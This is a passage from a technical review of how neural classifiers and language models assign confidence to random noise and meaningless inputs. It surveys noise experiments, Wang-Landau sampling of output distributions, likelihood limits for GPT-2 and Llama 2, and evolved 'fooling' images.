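|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout, softmax output | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout, ten separate sigmoid outputs | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so its output is piecewise linear, like that of a ReLU unit. The maxout network with a softmax output gave most of its probability to a single digit for all but 165 of the 10,000 images. Those 165 had confidences between 10% and 50%, so the average over all the images was between 91.4% and 92.1%, very close to the 91% that Hendrycks and Gimpel measured two years later on a digit network with different units.

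A sigmoid output converts each logit into a probability separately, using $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The ten probabilities need not sum to 1, so the network can return nearly zero for every digit. With this output layer, the error rate on noise inputs fell to 68%. The requirement that probabilities sum to 1 can therefore explain only part of the problem.

Goodfellow and colleagues used softmax regression, a single layer of weighted sums followed by softmax, to show that shallow linear models also make confident errors on noise. It made fewer errors than the deep network, though, and was less confident in them. The RBF network made no errors, as one would expect if its logits approach zero away from the training digits.

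The errors fell into very few classes. Of the softmax maxout network's false positives, 45.3% were classified as 5s and none as 8s, though an even split would have produced about 980 of each digit. On CIFAR-10, 49.7% were classified as frogs and none as aeroplanes, automobiles, horses, ships or trucks, so the rest must have been classified as birds, cats, deer or dogs. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the predicted class depends largely on the weights and little on the particular noise image. It also means that drawing more noise of this kind would be a poor way to find an image that the network confidently classifies as a truck.

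### Noise inside and outside the permitted range

Practically none of these noise images belongs to the input space, so the 98.35% does not estimate a share of it. In their other MNIST experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues used pixel values from 0 (no ink) to 1 (full ink). On that scale, half of the noise values are negative and another 16% are above 1. The probability that all 784 values of an image fall within the range is about $10^{-366}$.

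This noise is also much stronger than a digit. In pixel space, a typical MNIST digit lies about 9 units from the all-black image, uniform noise about 16, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 lies 28 units away. After Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of their uniform noise images by 1.5, which put the images about 24 units from black, their MNIST network classified half of them with at least 99.9% confidence. The Gaussian images are farther away even without scaling, so their strength alone might explain much of the confidence. The comparison is loose, because the networks differed and uniform noise contains only positive values while Gaussian noise is centred on zero.

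*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) gives a theoretical reason to expect strength to matter. It proves that the predictions of very large fully connected ReLU networks trained by gradient descent approach straight lines along every direction from the origin. Hein and colleagues' theorem relies on the same behaviour.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's average confidence of 83% on uniform noise is the closest thing to a measurement for valid images. They did not report how many images had confidence above 50%, but the average implies that at least 66% did. That minimum assumes those images all had 100% confidence and the rest had exactly 50%. Any less extreme split would require more images above 50%. If the noise covered the full range of pixel values, their network therefore made an error in Goodfellow and colleagues' sense on about two thirds or more of all possible 28 by 28 images.

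The average doesn't guarantee that any noise image reached a stricter threshold such as 90%, since all of them could have had 83% confidence. The AUROC of 99% suggests that few had confidence near the top of the range.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested two larger networks, both 40-layer residual networks, on Gaussian noise and, for comparison, on photographs of scenes from a separate dataset.

| Training data | Mean confidence on misclassified test images | On photographs of scenes | On Gaussian noise |
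|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 72% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66% | 56% | 77% |

Both networks had higher average confidence on noise than on real scenes. The CIFAR-100 network's average on noise was as high as the ten-class network's, even though confidence can be as low as 1% with 100 classes. The CIFAR-100 network was also more confident on noise, on average, than on the test photographs it got wrong.

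For the CIFAR-10 network, noise was slightly easier to detect than scenes, with an AUROC of 97% against 95%. This is probably because confidence varied less across noise images, so fewer of them scored as high as real photographs. On CIFAR-100 the order was reversed, with 88% for noise and 91% for scenes.

### Shuffled digits

Grezes (2023), in *Finite Gaussian Neurons*, tested whether noise has to be unusually strong to produce high confidence. The network had two fully connected layers of 64 units and classified over 97% of the validation digits correctly. Grezes gave it images of random pixels and MNIST digits with their pixels shuffled. Shuffling destroys the digit but keeps every pixel value, so each shuffled image has the same brightness and distance from an all-black image as the original.

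Most images in both sets got more than 50% confidence, though Grezes shows the results as histograms and doesn't give an exact share. The shuffled images still show that confident errors can occur without excess strength or invalid pixel values. These images are mostly black with scattered bright pixels, so they, like Gaussian noise, are not a uniform sample.

Grezes then trained a Bayesian neural network with the same layers. Such a network learns a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set of weights. To classify an image, Grezes drew 100 sets of weights from this distribution, ran the image through the network with each, and took the median probability for every digit. Only 6 to 7% of the images in either set of random images got more than 50% for any digit, compared with over 95% of real digits. Training took about 5,000 passes through the data, whereas 50 had been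 enough for the ordinary network.

The Bayesian network's advantage may come from disagreement between its sets of weights, since this result does not show that any single set gave low confidence. If 40 of the 100 sets assign a probability close to 1 to the digit 5, 30 to the digit 3 and 30 to the digit 2, the median probability of every digit is close to zero. The training data largely determine how a network must classify digits but not how it classifies noise, so different weights that fit the digits equally well can give different confident answers for noise.

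### The most confident of 134 million draws

The main evidence on the other side comes from Pearce and colleagues, who drew $2^{27}$ images uniformly at random from all 9 by 9 black-and-white images and ran them through a small network with three convolutional layers of ReLU units. They displayed the five images that the network classified most confidently as each digit, and all fifty were noisy but had digit-like features.

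They attribute this to filtering. A network learns to extract the features that distinguish its classes and discard the rest. A convolutional filter compares a small patch of its input with a pattern of weights and responds most strongly when the two match. Few patches of an unfamiliar image match, so the activations that reach the final layer tend to be weaker. The features that do match rarely occur in the combinations found in training images.

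To see how this affects confidence, write $h$ for the final layer's activations and $w_i$ for the weights of class $i$. Ignoring the constants, the class's logit is

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h = \lVert w_i \rVert\,\lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two vectors. Weaker activations shrink all the logits towards zero and so reduce the gaps between them. An unusual combination of features increases the angle to the best-matching class, which lowers the top logit.

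Pearce and colleagues condense this into a rough formula. It assumes that the weight vectors of the $K$ classes have equal length and spread out evenly, which they found to be approximately true of trained networks, and that all the losing classes lie at the same angle. Writing $s$ for the product of the two lengths and $\theta$ for the angle to the winning class, the confidence is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-s\left(\frac{1}{K-1} + \cos\theta\right)}}.$$

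For ten classes this gives:

| Strength $s$ | Familiar combination ($\cos\theta = 1$) | Less familiar combination ($\cos\theta = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.9999998% | 99.996% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 98.0% |
| 5 | 96.6% | 70.2% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 27.4% |

Suppose real digits have a strength of 20 and a cosine of 1. Noise with half that strength and half that cosine still gets 98% confidence. Filtering can therefore rank noise below nearly every digit even when the network is confident about the noise. This would explain how a detector can have an AUROC of 99% while average confidence on the same noise is 83%.

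Pearce and colleagues checked the account on larger residual networks. Unfamiliar images tended to produce weaker activations and less familiar combinations of activations, but these were real images from other datasets, not randomly drawn inputs. The researchers also trained networks of different depths on MNIST, using small pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar data, then swapped the two datasets. Deeper networks separated familiar from unfamiliar images better, even after extra layers had stopped improving their accuracy. This suggests that depth strengthens the filtering.

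The $2^{27}$ (about 134 million) draws can test whether confidence depends on digit-like features, because a sample that large contains some rough likenesses of digits. A typical draw agrees with any given 9 by 9 digit on 40 or 41 of the 81 pixels, but the closest draw should agree on about 65. If confidence had nothing to do with digit-like features, the top fifty would have looked like ordinary static.

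We learn much less from the test about how confident the network was on the other draws. The fifty images make up only about one in 2.7 million draws and come from the very top of the ranking. A network that gave 95% confidence to every draw could have produced the same fifty. Pearce and colleagues do not report what share of the draws passed any fixed confidence threshold, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether high confidence on noise is common or rare, even in this small space.

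The sample covers only about $6 \times 10^{-17}$ of the space, but it is large enough to measure that share, because a random sample of 134 million determines a percentage to within about 0.01 points however large the space is. Low coverage matters for rare images, which such a sample can easily miss. It also makes the test hard to repeat at the original size of 28 by 28 pixels. Among 134 million random black-and-white images of that size, the closest to a given digit would match it on only about 60% of the pixels, compared with 80% in the small format, so a network would have almost no digit-like images to rank highest.

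### Adding noise to photographs

Kang and colleagues trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of automobiles with increasing amounts of noise. As the noise grew, the average prediction moved towards 10% for each class.

An average like this can mislead, because a network that confidently called one noisy image a frog and the next a ship would also look undecided. Their main measure, which they also used on the corrupted photographs, avoids this problem by comparing each image's probabilities with the class frequencies before averaging the differences.

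Kang and colleagues explain this by a weakening signal, which the filtering account also predicts. They looked for the same weakening in AlexNet, an older design, with two common kinds of normalisation (steps that rescale a layer's activations) and with none, and saw similar trends in all three versions.

This experiment is the best evidence here that noise can reduce confidence in individual predictions, but every image in it began as a photograph. Adding noise to a photograph of an automobile shows which way the predictions move, but not where they would end up for noise alone. Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 77% on pure Gaussian noise, far above the 10% of a uniform prediction. The two results are compatible because the networks and the strength of the noise differed, and a prediction can move far towards 10% per class without reaching it.

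Kang and colleagues also found a case in which noise had the opposite effect. They trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs of faces, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. When they blurred the faces, the network's activations weakened and its output moved towards the best estimate possible without any information about the face. When they added impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, the activations grew stronger, the output moved away from that estimate and the estimated ages rose. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

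This network estimates a number rather than choosing among classes, but the suspected mechanism would also work in a classifier. Noise contains no objects, but it has plenty of texture and sharp edges. If a network recognises a class by such features, noise can supply them. Goodfellow and colleagues did not test whether this is why their CIFAR-10 network classified so many noise images as frogs.

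### Which factors decide the outcome

Training makes the clearest difference. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network to make no errors on Gaussian noise, compared with an error rate of 98.35% after ordinary training, without losing accuracy on digits. A network built from nearly linear parts can therefore give low confidence to this kind of noise. However, the improvement was narrow, because a single step along the gradient from a noise image produced errors again.

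Under ordinary training, the error rate on identical noise varied widely with architecture, from zero for the RBF network to 98.35% for maxout with softmax. These models differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show which difference is responsible. Changing only the output layer lowered the rate from 98.35% to 68%, though the two networks were trained separately.

Hein and colleagues showed that scaling up a noise image can raise a ReLU network's confidence on it to almost any level. Scale doesn't fully explain the confidence, though, because Grezes got confident predictions on shuffled digits without scaling them up. Reports of noise experiments often leave the scale unclear. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 is a severe test for a network trained on pixels between 0 and 1, but a much milder one if the training images were first rescaled to have a standard deviation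 of 1.

The type of noise had a smaller effect in the one direct comparison, where Gaussian and uniform noise differed by eight points on Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit network. Part of that gap may come from a difference in noise strength. The face experiment shows that the type can matter much more when the noise happens to resemble something the network has learned to use. In that experiment, impulse noise had the opposite effect to blur.

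These networks range from a single layer to a few dozen, and most were trained on small images of digits or objects. The percentages cannot be applied to the much larger vision models of 2026. Measuring those models would take only a few thousand random draws each, but experimenters would need to report the pixel scale, the average confidence, and the share of images above several confidence thresholds.

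## Estimates of how many inputs receive each output

A computer that processes a billion random images a second classifies about $3 \times 10^{16}$ in a year. If one input in $10^{30}$ receives a certain output, the computer would need about 30 trillion years to find the first example, even though $10^{1858}$ images in a space of $10^{1888}$ would receive that output. Physicists have the same problem when they simulate matter. Weigel, Riedel and Zierenberg (2024), in *Machine Learning the Density of States*, describe the mixed states of a material changing phase as "practically invisible" in standard simulations.

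One way around this is importance sampling, which the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* uses for rare outputs of language models. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ under the distribution of interest, and $q(x)$ its probability under another distribution that favours the rare output $t$. If $M(x)$ is the model's output, then

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{I}[M(x) = t]\right],$$

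where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. An input that $q$ produces a million times as often as $p$ counts for a millionth. The difficulty is choosing $q$, since that takes some knowledge of which inputs lead to the rare output. The Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists introduced in 2001, works out a suitable weighting during the run.

### How the sampler counts

Liu and colleagues adapted this algorithm to classifiers with two classes and a single logit $z$. Their sampler estimates the natural logarithm of the output distribution, $S(z) = \ln \rho(z)$. In physics, $z$ would be the energy of a system and $S$ its entropy. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. There are $256^{784} \approx e^{4347}$ greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so $S$ is at most about 4,347 for any bin.

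The sampler moves through the input space by changing pixels. For each bin, it stores a running estimate $\tilde{S}$ of $S$ and a count $H$ of visits, both starting at zero.

1. From the current image $x$, propose an image $x'$ with a changed pixel.
2. Move to $x'$ with probability $\min(1, e^{\tilde{S}(x) - \tilde{S}(x')})$, where $\tilde{S}(x)$ is the estimate for the bin that $x$ falls in. Otherwise stay at $x$.
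3. Add a fixed step, $\ln f$, to $\tilde{S}$ for the bin the sampler is now in, and add 1 to $H$ for the same bin.
4. Once $H$ is roughly flat, reset it to zero, halve $\ln f$, keep $\tilde{S}$ and start the next iteration.

Each visit to a bin makes the next visit less likely, so the sampler moves towards outputs it has rarely visited. In the long run, it visits each bin in proportion to $\rho(z)\,e^{-\tilde{S}(z)}$. If all bins get the same number of visits, this product is the same for all of them, so $\tilde{S}$ equals $\ln \rho$ plus a constant. The known size of the input space determines the constant.

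In a hypothetical space of 1,000,000 images, 999,000 are in bin A and 1,000 are in bin B, and each proposal is an image picked at random. The correct $\tilde{S}$ is higher for A by $\ln 999$, or about 6.9. With these values, a sampler in A draws an image from B once in 1,000 proposals and always accepts it. A sampler in B draws an image from A 999 times in 1,000 but accepts only one in 999 of them. The sampler therefore leaves either bin about once per 1,000 steps there and spends half its time in each. If $\tilde{S}$ for A is still too low, the sampler spends more than half its time in A, which raises the estimate.

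Random pixel changes are poor proposals in a real image space because nearly all of them turn static into other static with almost the same logit, so they rarely produce an image from a rare bin. Liu and colleagues' Gradient-based Wang-Landau sampler uses the network's gradient to choose the changes. It interpolates $\tilde{S}$ between bins to obtain a slope, multiplies that slope by the gradient of the logit with respect to the pixels, and favours pixel changes that should lead to a less visited output.

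Favouring some changes would distort the count, so the acceptance probability gets a correction:

$$\min\left(1,\; e^{\tilde{S}(x) - \tilde{S}(x')}\,\frac{q(x \mid x')}{q(x' \mid x)}\right),$$

where $q(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$. If the gradient makes a step 50 times as likely as the step back, the extra factor is 1/50. This correction is what separates the method from gradient ascent, which can find a confident nonsense image but gives no estimate of how many there are.

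### Every 5 by 5 image

For a first test, Liu and colleagues cropped and shrank MNIST zeros and ones to 5 by 5 black-and-white images. They trained a small convolutional network on these to 99.7% test accuracy, then ran it on all $2^{25}$ possible images, about 34 million. The sampler's estimate matched the full count almost exactly.

The distribution of logits peaked near −5, which corresponds to 99.3% confidence in one class, apparently the zeros. The peak was so wide that it covered almost the entire range of outputs. The researchers had expected most images to have a logit near 0, meaning 50% confidence, with a small peak of digits on either side.

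The count is complete, so sampling error cannot explain this result. It is strong evidence that a classifier can be confident about most of its input space, but weaker evidence that it is confident about nonsense. A 5 by 5 grid is too coarse for legible digits (Pearce and colleagues considered 9 by 9 about the minimum), so people would struggle to say which of the 34 million images are meaningless. In the samples Liu and colleagues examined, very negative logits went with black pixels in the centre and positive logits with white ones, which is a sensible way to tell a zero from a one in so small a picture.

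The match also tests the sampler only over a short range of $S$, from 0 to 17.3 with 34 million images. In the full MNIST format, $S$ can differ between bins by thousands.

### Zeros and ones in the original format

The second test used the 28 by 28 images with 256 grey levels and the convolutional network with 97.8% test accuracy from the first section. Its logits for test digits ran from −20 to 12. The sampler found by far the most images near −55, at the negative edge of the range, and fewer and fewer as the logit rose to 18.

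At a logit of −55, the network's probability for the digit 1 is about $10^{-24}$. For the most confidently classified zeros in the test set, it is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. So the network was more confident about static than about any real digit. If nearly all random images have logits near −55, a confidence-based detector would rank static as more normal than every digit, and its AUROC on static would be close to 0%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's network had an AUROC of 99% on uniform noise. The two networks differ in design and task, but the contrast means we cannot assume that a classifier is less confident about noise than about real data.

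Most of this finding doesn't depend on the new sampler. Liu and colleagues also ran the older version, which changes pixels at random, for 60 million steps over about ten days, and it found only logits between about −55 and −53. They had tested their code on a standard physics problem, a 16 by 16 grid of tiny magnets, so a programming error is unlikely to explain this. A few thousand uniform draws would be enough to confirm where most images' logits lie. The narrow range also fits the calculation for linear classifiers, in which noise images all get similar logits.

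Liu and colleagues suggest that the network classifies static as a zero because static resembles zeros slightly more than ones. On their measure of pixel distance, uniform noise was 0.312 from the zeros and 0.324 from the ones, while the two kinds of digit were 0.165 apart. A written 1 leaves most of the image black, whereas static is bright all over. In the samples, black backgrounds became more common as the logit rose. They conjecture that the network relies heavily on the background to tell the digits apart, but say that more rigorous experiments are needed to confirm this.

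Two features of the network may have made it easy to rely on the background. First, its convolutional layers respond to small patches, and it then averages the responses, which discards most of the information about where the patches were. Second, it receives each pixel as one of 256 separate categories (a one-hot encoding) instead of a number. This encoding doesn't mark grey level 100 as similar to 101, and the network gets little training on levels that rarely occur in the training digits. Most image classifiers receive brightness as a number, so they may respond quite differently to static.

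### What people saw at the outputs of real digits

To see which images share outputs with digits, Liu and colleagues divided the logits above −30 into groups about five units wide and collected 200 images from each. The sampler made 50,000 single-pixel changes between one collected image and the next, an average of 64 per pixel, so that consecutive images would not be near copies. They looked through the groups at the negative and positive ends of the range and found no images recognisable as digits.

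This is the most direct evidence so far on why classifiers are confident about nonsense inputs. Static at −55 is outside the range that real digits produce, so a simple rule could reject it. But the images in these groups would pass that rule, because the network gives them the same scores as digits.

Zero digits among 200 images does not mean that there are none. If the true recognisable share were $s$, the chance of seeing no digit in 200 independent draws would be $(1-s)^{200}$:

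| True recognisable share | Chance of no digit in 200 draws |
|---|---|
| 4.7% | 0.007% |
| 1.5% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 82% |

The usual 95% upper bound on the recognisable share is therefore about 1.5%. A network like the invented model B, with a recognisable share of 4.7%, would almost certainly have produced at least one digit. But we cannot tell from the sample whether the share is 0.1% or $10^{-400}$, and the counting argument is the only reason to expect a share closer to $10^{-400}$.

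Even the 1.5% bound assumes independent, representative draws. The sampler moves by small changes, so it could stay among images of static and never reach an isolated cluster of digits. Within a group, it also visits each narrow range of logits about equally often, though the lower ranges contain vastly more images. The 1.5% therefore bounds the recognisable share of the sampler's visits, and it bounds the recognisable share of images only if that share is similar across the group.

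In later work, Liu and colleagues used the same method on other networks and found readable digits for some of them. This shows that the method can reach digits, so it is less likely that the sampler simply can't find them, but the landscape it has to cross is different for each network.

The third test used ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network that classified every test digit correctly. Its logits for sampled images went as low as −220, and all the images with logits between −220 and −33 were unrecognisable. The sampler took very long to get past −33, where the output distribution seemed to drop sharply. Liu and colleagues therefore ran it separately between −30 and 20, where the digits' logits lay. The images sampled in this range had patterns like those for the smaller network, but with broader noisy edges.

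This run had not converged, and Liu and colleagues decline to draw conclusions from it about relative counts. Separate runs also cannot show how many more images lie below the cliff than above it, unless the two ranges overlap. Even so, Liu and colleagues state in the abstract of the published 2023 paper that both networks gave very negative logits to most unrecognisable images. The evidence for this claim is much better for the convolutional network than for ResNet-18.

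### A ratio larger than the input space

In Liu and colleagues' preprint, few images receive the outputs that the convolutional network gives to digits. Images with a logit of −20 are $e^{2000}$ times rarer than those with a logit near −55, and images with a logit of 18 are $e^{5500}$ times rarer.

The second figure, a ratio of $e^{5500}$, is impossible because the space holds only $e^{4347}$ images. Even if all of them had logits near −55, that ratio would leave only $e^{-1153}$ of an image at a logit of 18. The sampler collected images there, so the true ratio cannot exceed $e^{4347}$. The abstract of the published version contains no ratios.

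A ratio of $e^{2000}$ is possible, but it would leave at most $10^{1019}$ images in the bin at −20 and fewer in every bin above it. By the estimate in the first section, a single MNIST digit has at least $10^{1416}$ legible versions that differ from it by moderate noise. Nearly all legible images would then have to lie below −20, where the network classifies them as zeros even if they show a 1. This might be true of a network that depends on black backgrounds, since noise would remove that cue. Or the ratio may be far too large. Adding noise to test images of ones and recording the logits would show which explanation is correct.

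An error of this kind is not surprising, because the figures come from the fifth iteration of an unfinished run. If $\ln f$ started at 1, as is common, five halvings leave it at about 0.03, whereas physicists often continue to around $10^{-8}$. The estimate also keeps the larger steps added in earlier iterations. The test for flatness was loose too, since $H$ counted as flat if the difference between its fullest and emptiest bins was smaller than the average number of visits per bin. With an average of 1,000 visits, one bin could have 600 and another 1,500.

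Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that the combined method converges, though proofs exist for each of its two components. The ratios are best taken qualitatively. Images become rarer as the logit rises from −55, probably by an enormous factor, but the run doesn't establish its size.

### Ratings weighted by the output distribution

Finding no digits in a few hundred samples is a crude way to compare networks. *OMNIINPUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares them by precision and recall instead. People rate samples from each output bin between 0 (not the target digit) and 1 (clearly the target digit), and the average rating in bin $z$ is $r(z)$. If the target is the digit 1, an input counts as a 1 when the network's output is at or above a threshold $\lambda$. Precision is the recognisable share from the first section, with both sums restricted to bins at or above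 $\lambda$. One minus the precision is the share of confident answers that people would reject. Recall is the share of all images of the digit 1 that the network places at or above $\lambda$, so it is proportional to $\sum_{z \ge \lambda} r(z)\,\rho(z)$. Nobody knows how many images of the digit 1 exist, but the number is the same for every network, so recall can be compared between networks.

When $\rho$ falls as steeply as it did for the convolutional network, the largest bin is the one just above the threshold, so the precision is almost equal to $r(\lambda)$ whether neighbouring bins differ by a factor of $e^{50}$ or $e^{100}$. But an error of 100 in $S$ multiplies the recall by $e^{100}$, so the comparisons of recall are much less reliable.

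Liu and colleagues trained several networks on images of zeros and ones and treated the 1 as the target. They added noise to the training images for some of the networks.

| Network | Test accuracy | Images at high logits |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 97.87% | Black backgrounds, no recognisable digits |
| Convolutional, trained with noise | 99.33% | Almost no recognisable digits |
| Fully connected | 99.95% | Zeros with black and white swapped |
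| ResNet, trained with noise | 99.95% | Noisy but recognisable ones |

Both convolutional networks had almost zero precision at every threshold. For the one trained without noise, the average rating was 0 at logits from 9 to 12, a range that includes the highest logits for test images of ones in the earlier study. The ResNet trained with noise did best, with average ratings from 0.83 to 0.90 at logits from 40 to 43. The fully connected network came second but had the same test accuracy as the ResNet, so comparing their test accuracy could not have revealed the difference.

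The fully connected network had ordinary training, but people rated many of its high-logit images as ones. Liu and colleagues think it had learned to treat an inverted zero as a 1, since inversion turns the dark hole in the middle of a zero into a bright stroke. So the inputs that receive an ordinary classifier's highest outputs are not always mostly nonsense. The ratings show that people could read the images as ones, though the network may have been responding to something else.

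High precision at the highest logits also doesn't imply high precision at lower ones. A threshold of 43 can exclude nearly all images except those that best fit the network's criteria. Many real digits may receive lower logits. Far more images qualify at those logits, and the precision depends on what those images look like.

The researchers also trained a network as a generative model, which learns what 1s look like instead of how they differ from 0s. It produced cleaner 1s with little variety, and it had fairly good precision but low recall. They point out that a classifier that gave high logits to all 1s and nothing else could serve as a generator, because searching for inputs with high logits would always produce a 1. They speculate that a perfect classifier and a perfect generator would be the same model.

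On the fully connected network, 40 to 50 rated images per bin were enough for the precision-recall curve to settle. The researchers also tried replacing the raters with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which uses the internal features of another trained network to compare generated images with real ones, but this worked badly. Lower values are supposed to mean a closer match, yet the convolutional network's unreadable images scored from 346 to 365 and the ResNet's readable ones from 360 to 376. The metric can fail in the same way as the classifiers because its network is also given inputs unlike its training data.

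Results for colour photographs were no better than those for the convolutional digit network. A ResNet that distinguished CIFAR-10 aeroplanes from automobiles with 93.34% accuracy had a precision of almost zero. Liu and colleagues looked at about 100 images in each of 299 bins. Some images at the extremes contained hints of shapes, but the images were generally uninformative. A second sampling method based on different principles produced similar images, so the result is probably not an artefact of the sampler.

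They also tested DistilBERT, a small language model they had trained to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Its accuracy was 91%. The sampler found the ten-token input "brave searing vivid nbl restoring uploaded sleeps loyalists" at a logit of 7, which means 99.9% confidence that the review is positive. Inputs of 66 tokens typically began with a word such as "positive" or "dazzling", followed by dozens of unrelated words. The classifier gave a confident answer if a few positive keywords were present, whatever surrounded them.

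### Newer samplers

In 2023 Liu and colleagues chose DistilBERT because their sampler was too slow for large language models. A 2024 revision of the paper, *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data*, added faster methods. One changes many positions of an input at once instead of a single pixel or token. Another, parallel tempering, runs several copies of the sampler side by side, each weighted differently toward high or low outputs. The copies occasionally exchange inputs so that one stuck in a region can leave it. A final reweighting step combines the samples from all the copies into a single estimate of $\rho$.

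Physicists are also extending Wang-Landau sampling, and Weigel and colleagues have worked on a version that uses neural networks to study physical systems. *Density of States in Neural Networks* applies the original algorithm to neural networks, to count how many settings of a network's parameters produce each value of the training loss. That count relates to how easily training can find a good fit. It doesn't measure how many nonsense inputs a particular trained network classifies confidently.

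### Why a language model is different

A language model such as GPT-2 assigns a probability to a string by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Liu and colleagues used the negative log-likelihood (NLL), averaged over the tokens, as the output. A low NLL means the model assigns the string a high probability. They sampled strings of 25 and 100 tokens for the smallest GPT-2, and of 25 tokens for Llama 2, a larger model from Meta.

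At the lowest NLLs, the strings were repetitive. One with an NLL of about 1.5 mostly repeated the words "grocery stores", and Llama 2 produced long runs of "up and up and up". Around 3.5, many of GPT-2's strings read like fragments of web pages, and some contained what looked like company or email addresses. At about 5.5, most were barely understandable. The most probable strings were therefore not the most meaningful. Repetitive strings have low NLLs because the next token is easy to predict once a phrase has occurred several times.

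High probability for nonsense is possible here as well, but there is a limit to how much of it a language model can have. The probabilities of all strings of a given length must sum to 1. At most $1/p$ strings can therefore have a probability of $p$ or more. For 25 tokens with an average NLL of $z$, the probability of the string is $e^{-25z}$, so at most $e^{25z}$ strings can score $z$ or lower:

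| Average NLL | Typical probability per token | Most strings that can score this low | Sampled strings from GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 22% | $10^{16}$ | Repeated phrases |
| 3.5 | 3% | $10^{38}$ | Many readable fragments |
| 5.5 | 0.4% | $10^{60}$ | Mostly hard to understand |

The full space contains $3 \times 10^{117}$ strings. Regardless of how GPT-2 was trained, at most one string in about $10^{57}$ could have an NLL of 5.5 or lower. The same constraint implies that the average NLL of uniformly random strings is at least $\ln 50{,}257 \approx 10.8$ for any model with GPT-2's vocabulary.

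A classifier's probabilities must sum to 1 over the classes for each input separately, so it can give 99.99% confidence to every image in the input space. A language model's probabilities must instead sum to 1 over all strings, so making one string more probable makes others less probable. Training on real text puts most of the probability on strings that resemble real text.

Many strings with a reasonably low NLL may still be meaningless. The limit on the number of strings rises by a factor of about $10^{22}$ between an NLL of 3.5 and 5.5. If the actual counts rise anywhere near as steeply, a uniform draw from all strings below 5.5 will almost always return one near 5.5, where most samples were hard to understand. Ordinary text generation avoids this because it draws strings in proportion to their probability.

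The limit also applies only to the probability of the whole string. At each position, a language model is a classifier with 50,257 classes that must predict a next token, whatever came before. It can assign a very low probability to a meaningless passage and still give one next token a probability close to 1.

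## Searches that start from noise and raise confidence

A search uses the network's outputs to choose which input to try next, so it can find nonsense inputs that the network classifies confidently but that random sampling would miss. A successful search proves that such inputs exist. The number of steps and the size of the changes show how easy these inputs are to reach, but not how much of the input space they fill.

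A search that fails to reach high confidence is harder to interpret than one that succeeds. It can stall at an image that no small change improves, even though other images would get higher confidence, so the low result may be due to the search, the network or both.

### Evolving images for digits and photographs

Nguyen and colleagues ran the first large set of such searches, using two networks. One was a version of LeNet, an early convolutional design, which misclassified 0.94% of the MNIST test digits. The other was AlexNet, trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. AlexNet's top-ranked class was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs.

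The evolutionary algorithm stores the best image found so far for every class. In each round it picks a stored image at random, mutates it and runs it through the network. If the new image scores higher for any class than that class's stored image, it replaces the stored one. A mutated copy of one class's image can therefore become the best image for another class.

The evolutionary search represented images in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel value is a separate number that starts as uniform random noise and mutates independently. The indirect encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Evolution changes the CPPN, so one mutation can affect the whole image. The CPPN's units include sine and Gaussian functions, which tend to produce repetition and symmetry.

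The CPPN encoding can produce recognisable images. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already used it to breed pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet's labels for those pictures often matched the visitors' names for them. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped their own searches would produce recognisable images too.

| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
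| LeNet (MNIST) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (MNIST) | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

On MNIST, both encodings produced unrecognisable images that the classifier labelled with near certainty. On ImageNet, the CPPN images reached a median confidence similar to that of natural photographs, but direct encoding reached 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes.

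The poor result for direct encoding is weak evidence that AlexNet resists static, because the search was poorly suited to large images. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, and each mutation initially changed about a tenth of them at random. The effects of those changes mostly cancel out, for the same reason that random shifts barely moved the logit of the linear classifier described earlier. The mutation rate also halved every 1,000 generations. By generation 15,000, a mutation changed less than one value on average, so the last quarter of the run could have achieved very little.

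A third method, gradient ascent, supports this reading. It calculates how the probability of a class responds to each pixel, then changes all the pixels to raise that probability. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet image with a little noise added, and reached 99.99% confidence with images that were still mostly unrecognisable. Like direct encoding, gradient ascent can set each pixel freely, but it calculates the direction of each change instead of relying on trial and error. A penalty on extreme pixel values made the images more recognisable and lowered the confidence slightly.

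### What the evolved images contained

The evolved CPPN images contained features associated with their labels. The image for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons, and the one for "starfish" combined orange with the blue of water. Images evolved for the digit 1 tended to have vertical bars. People would not have named these objects from the images alone, but when given the label they could often see what had triggered it.

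Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the search, which rewards only the features that distinguish a class from the others. A baseball without a round outline is still more like a baseball than like any of the other 999 classes.

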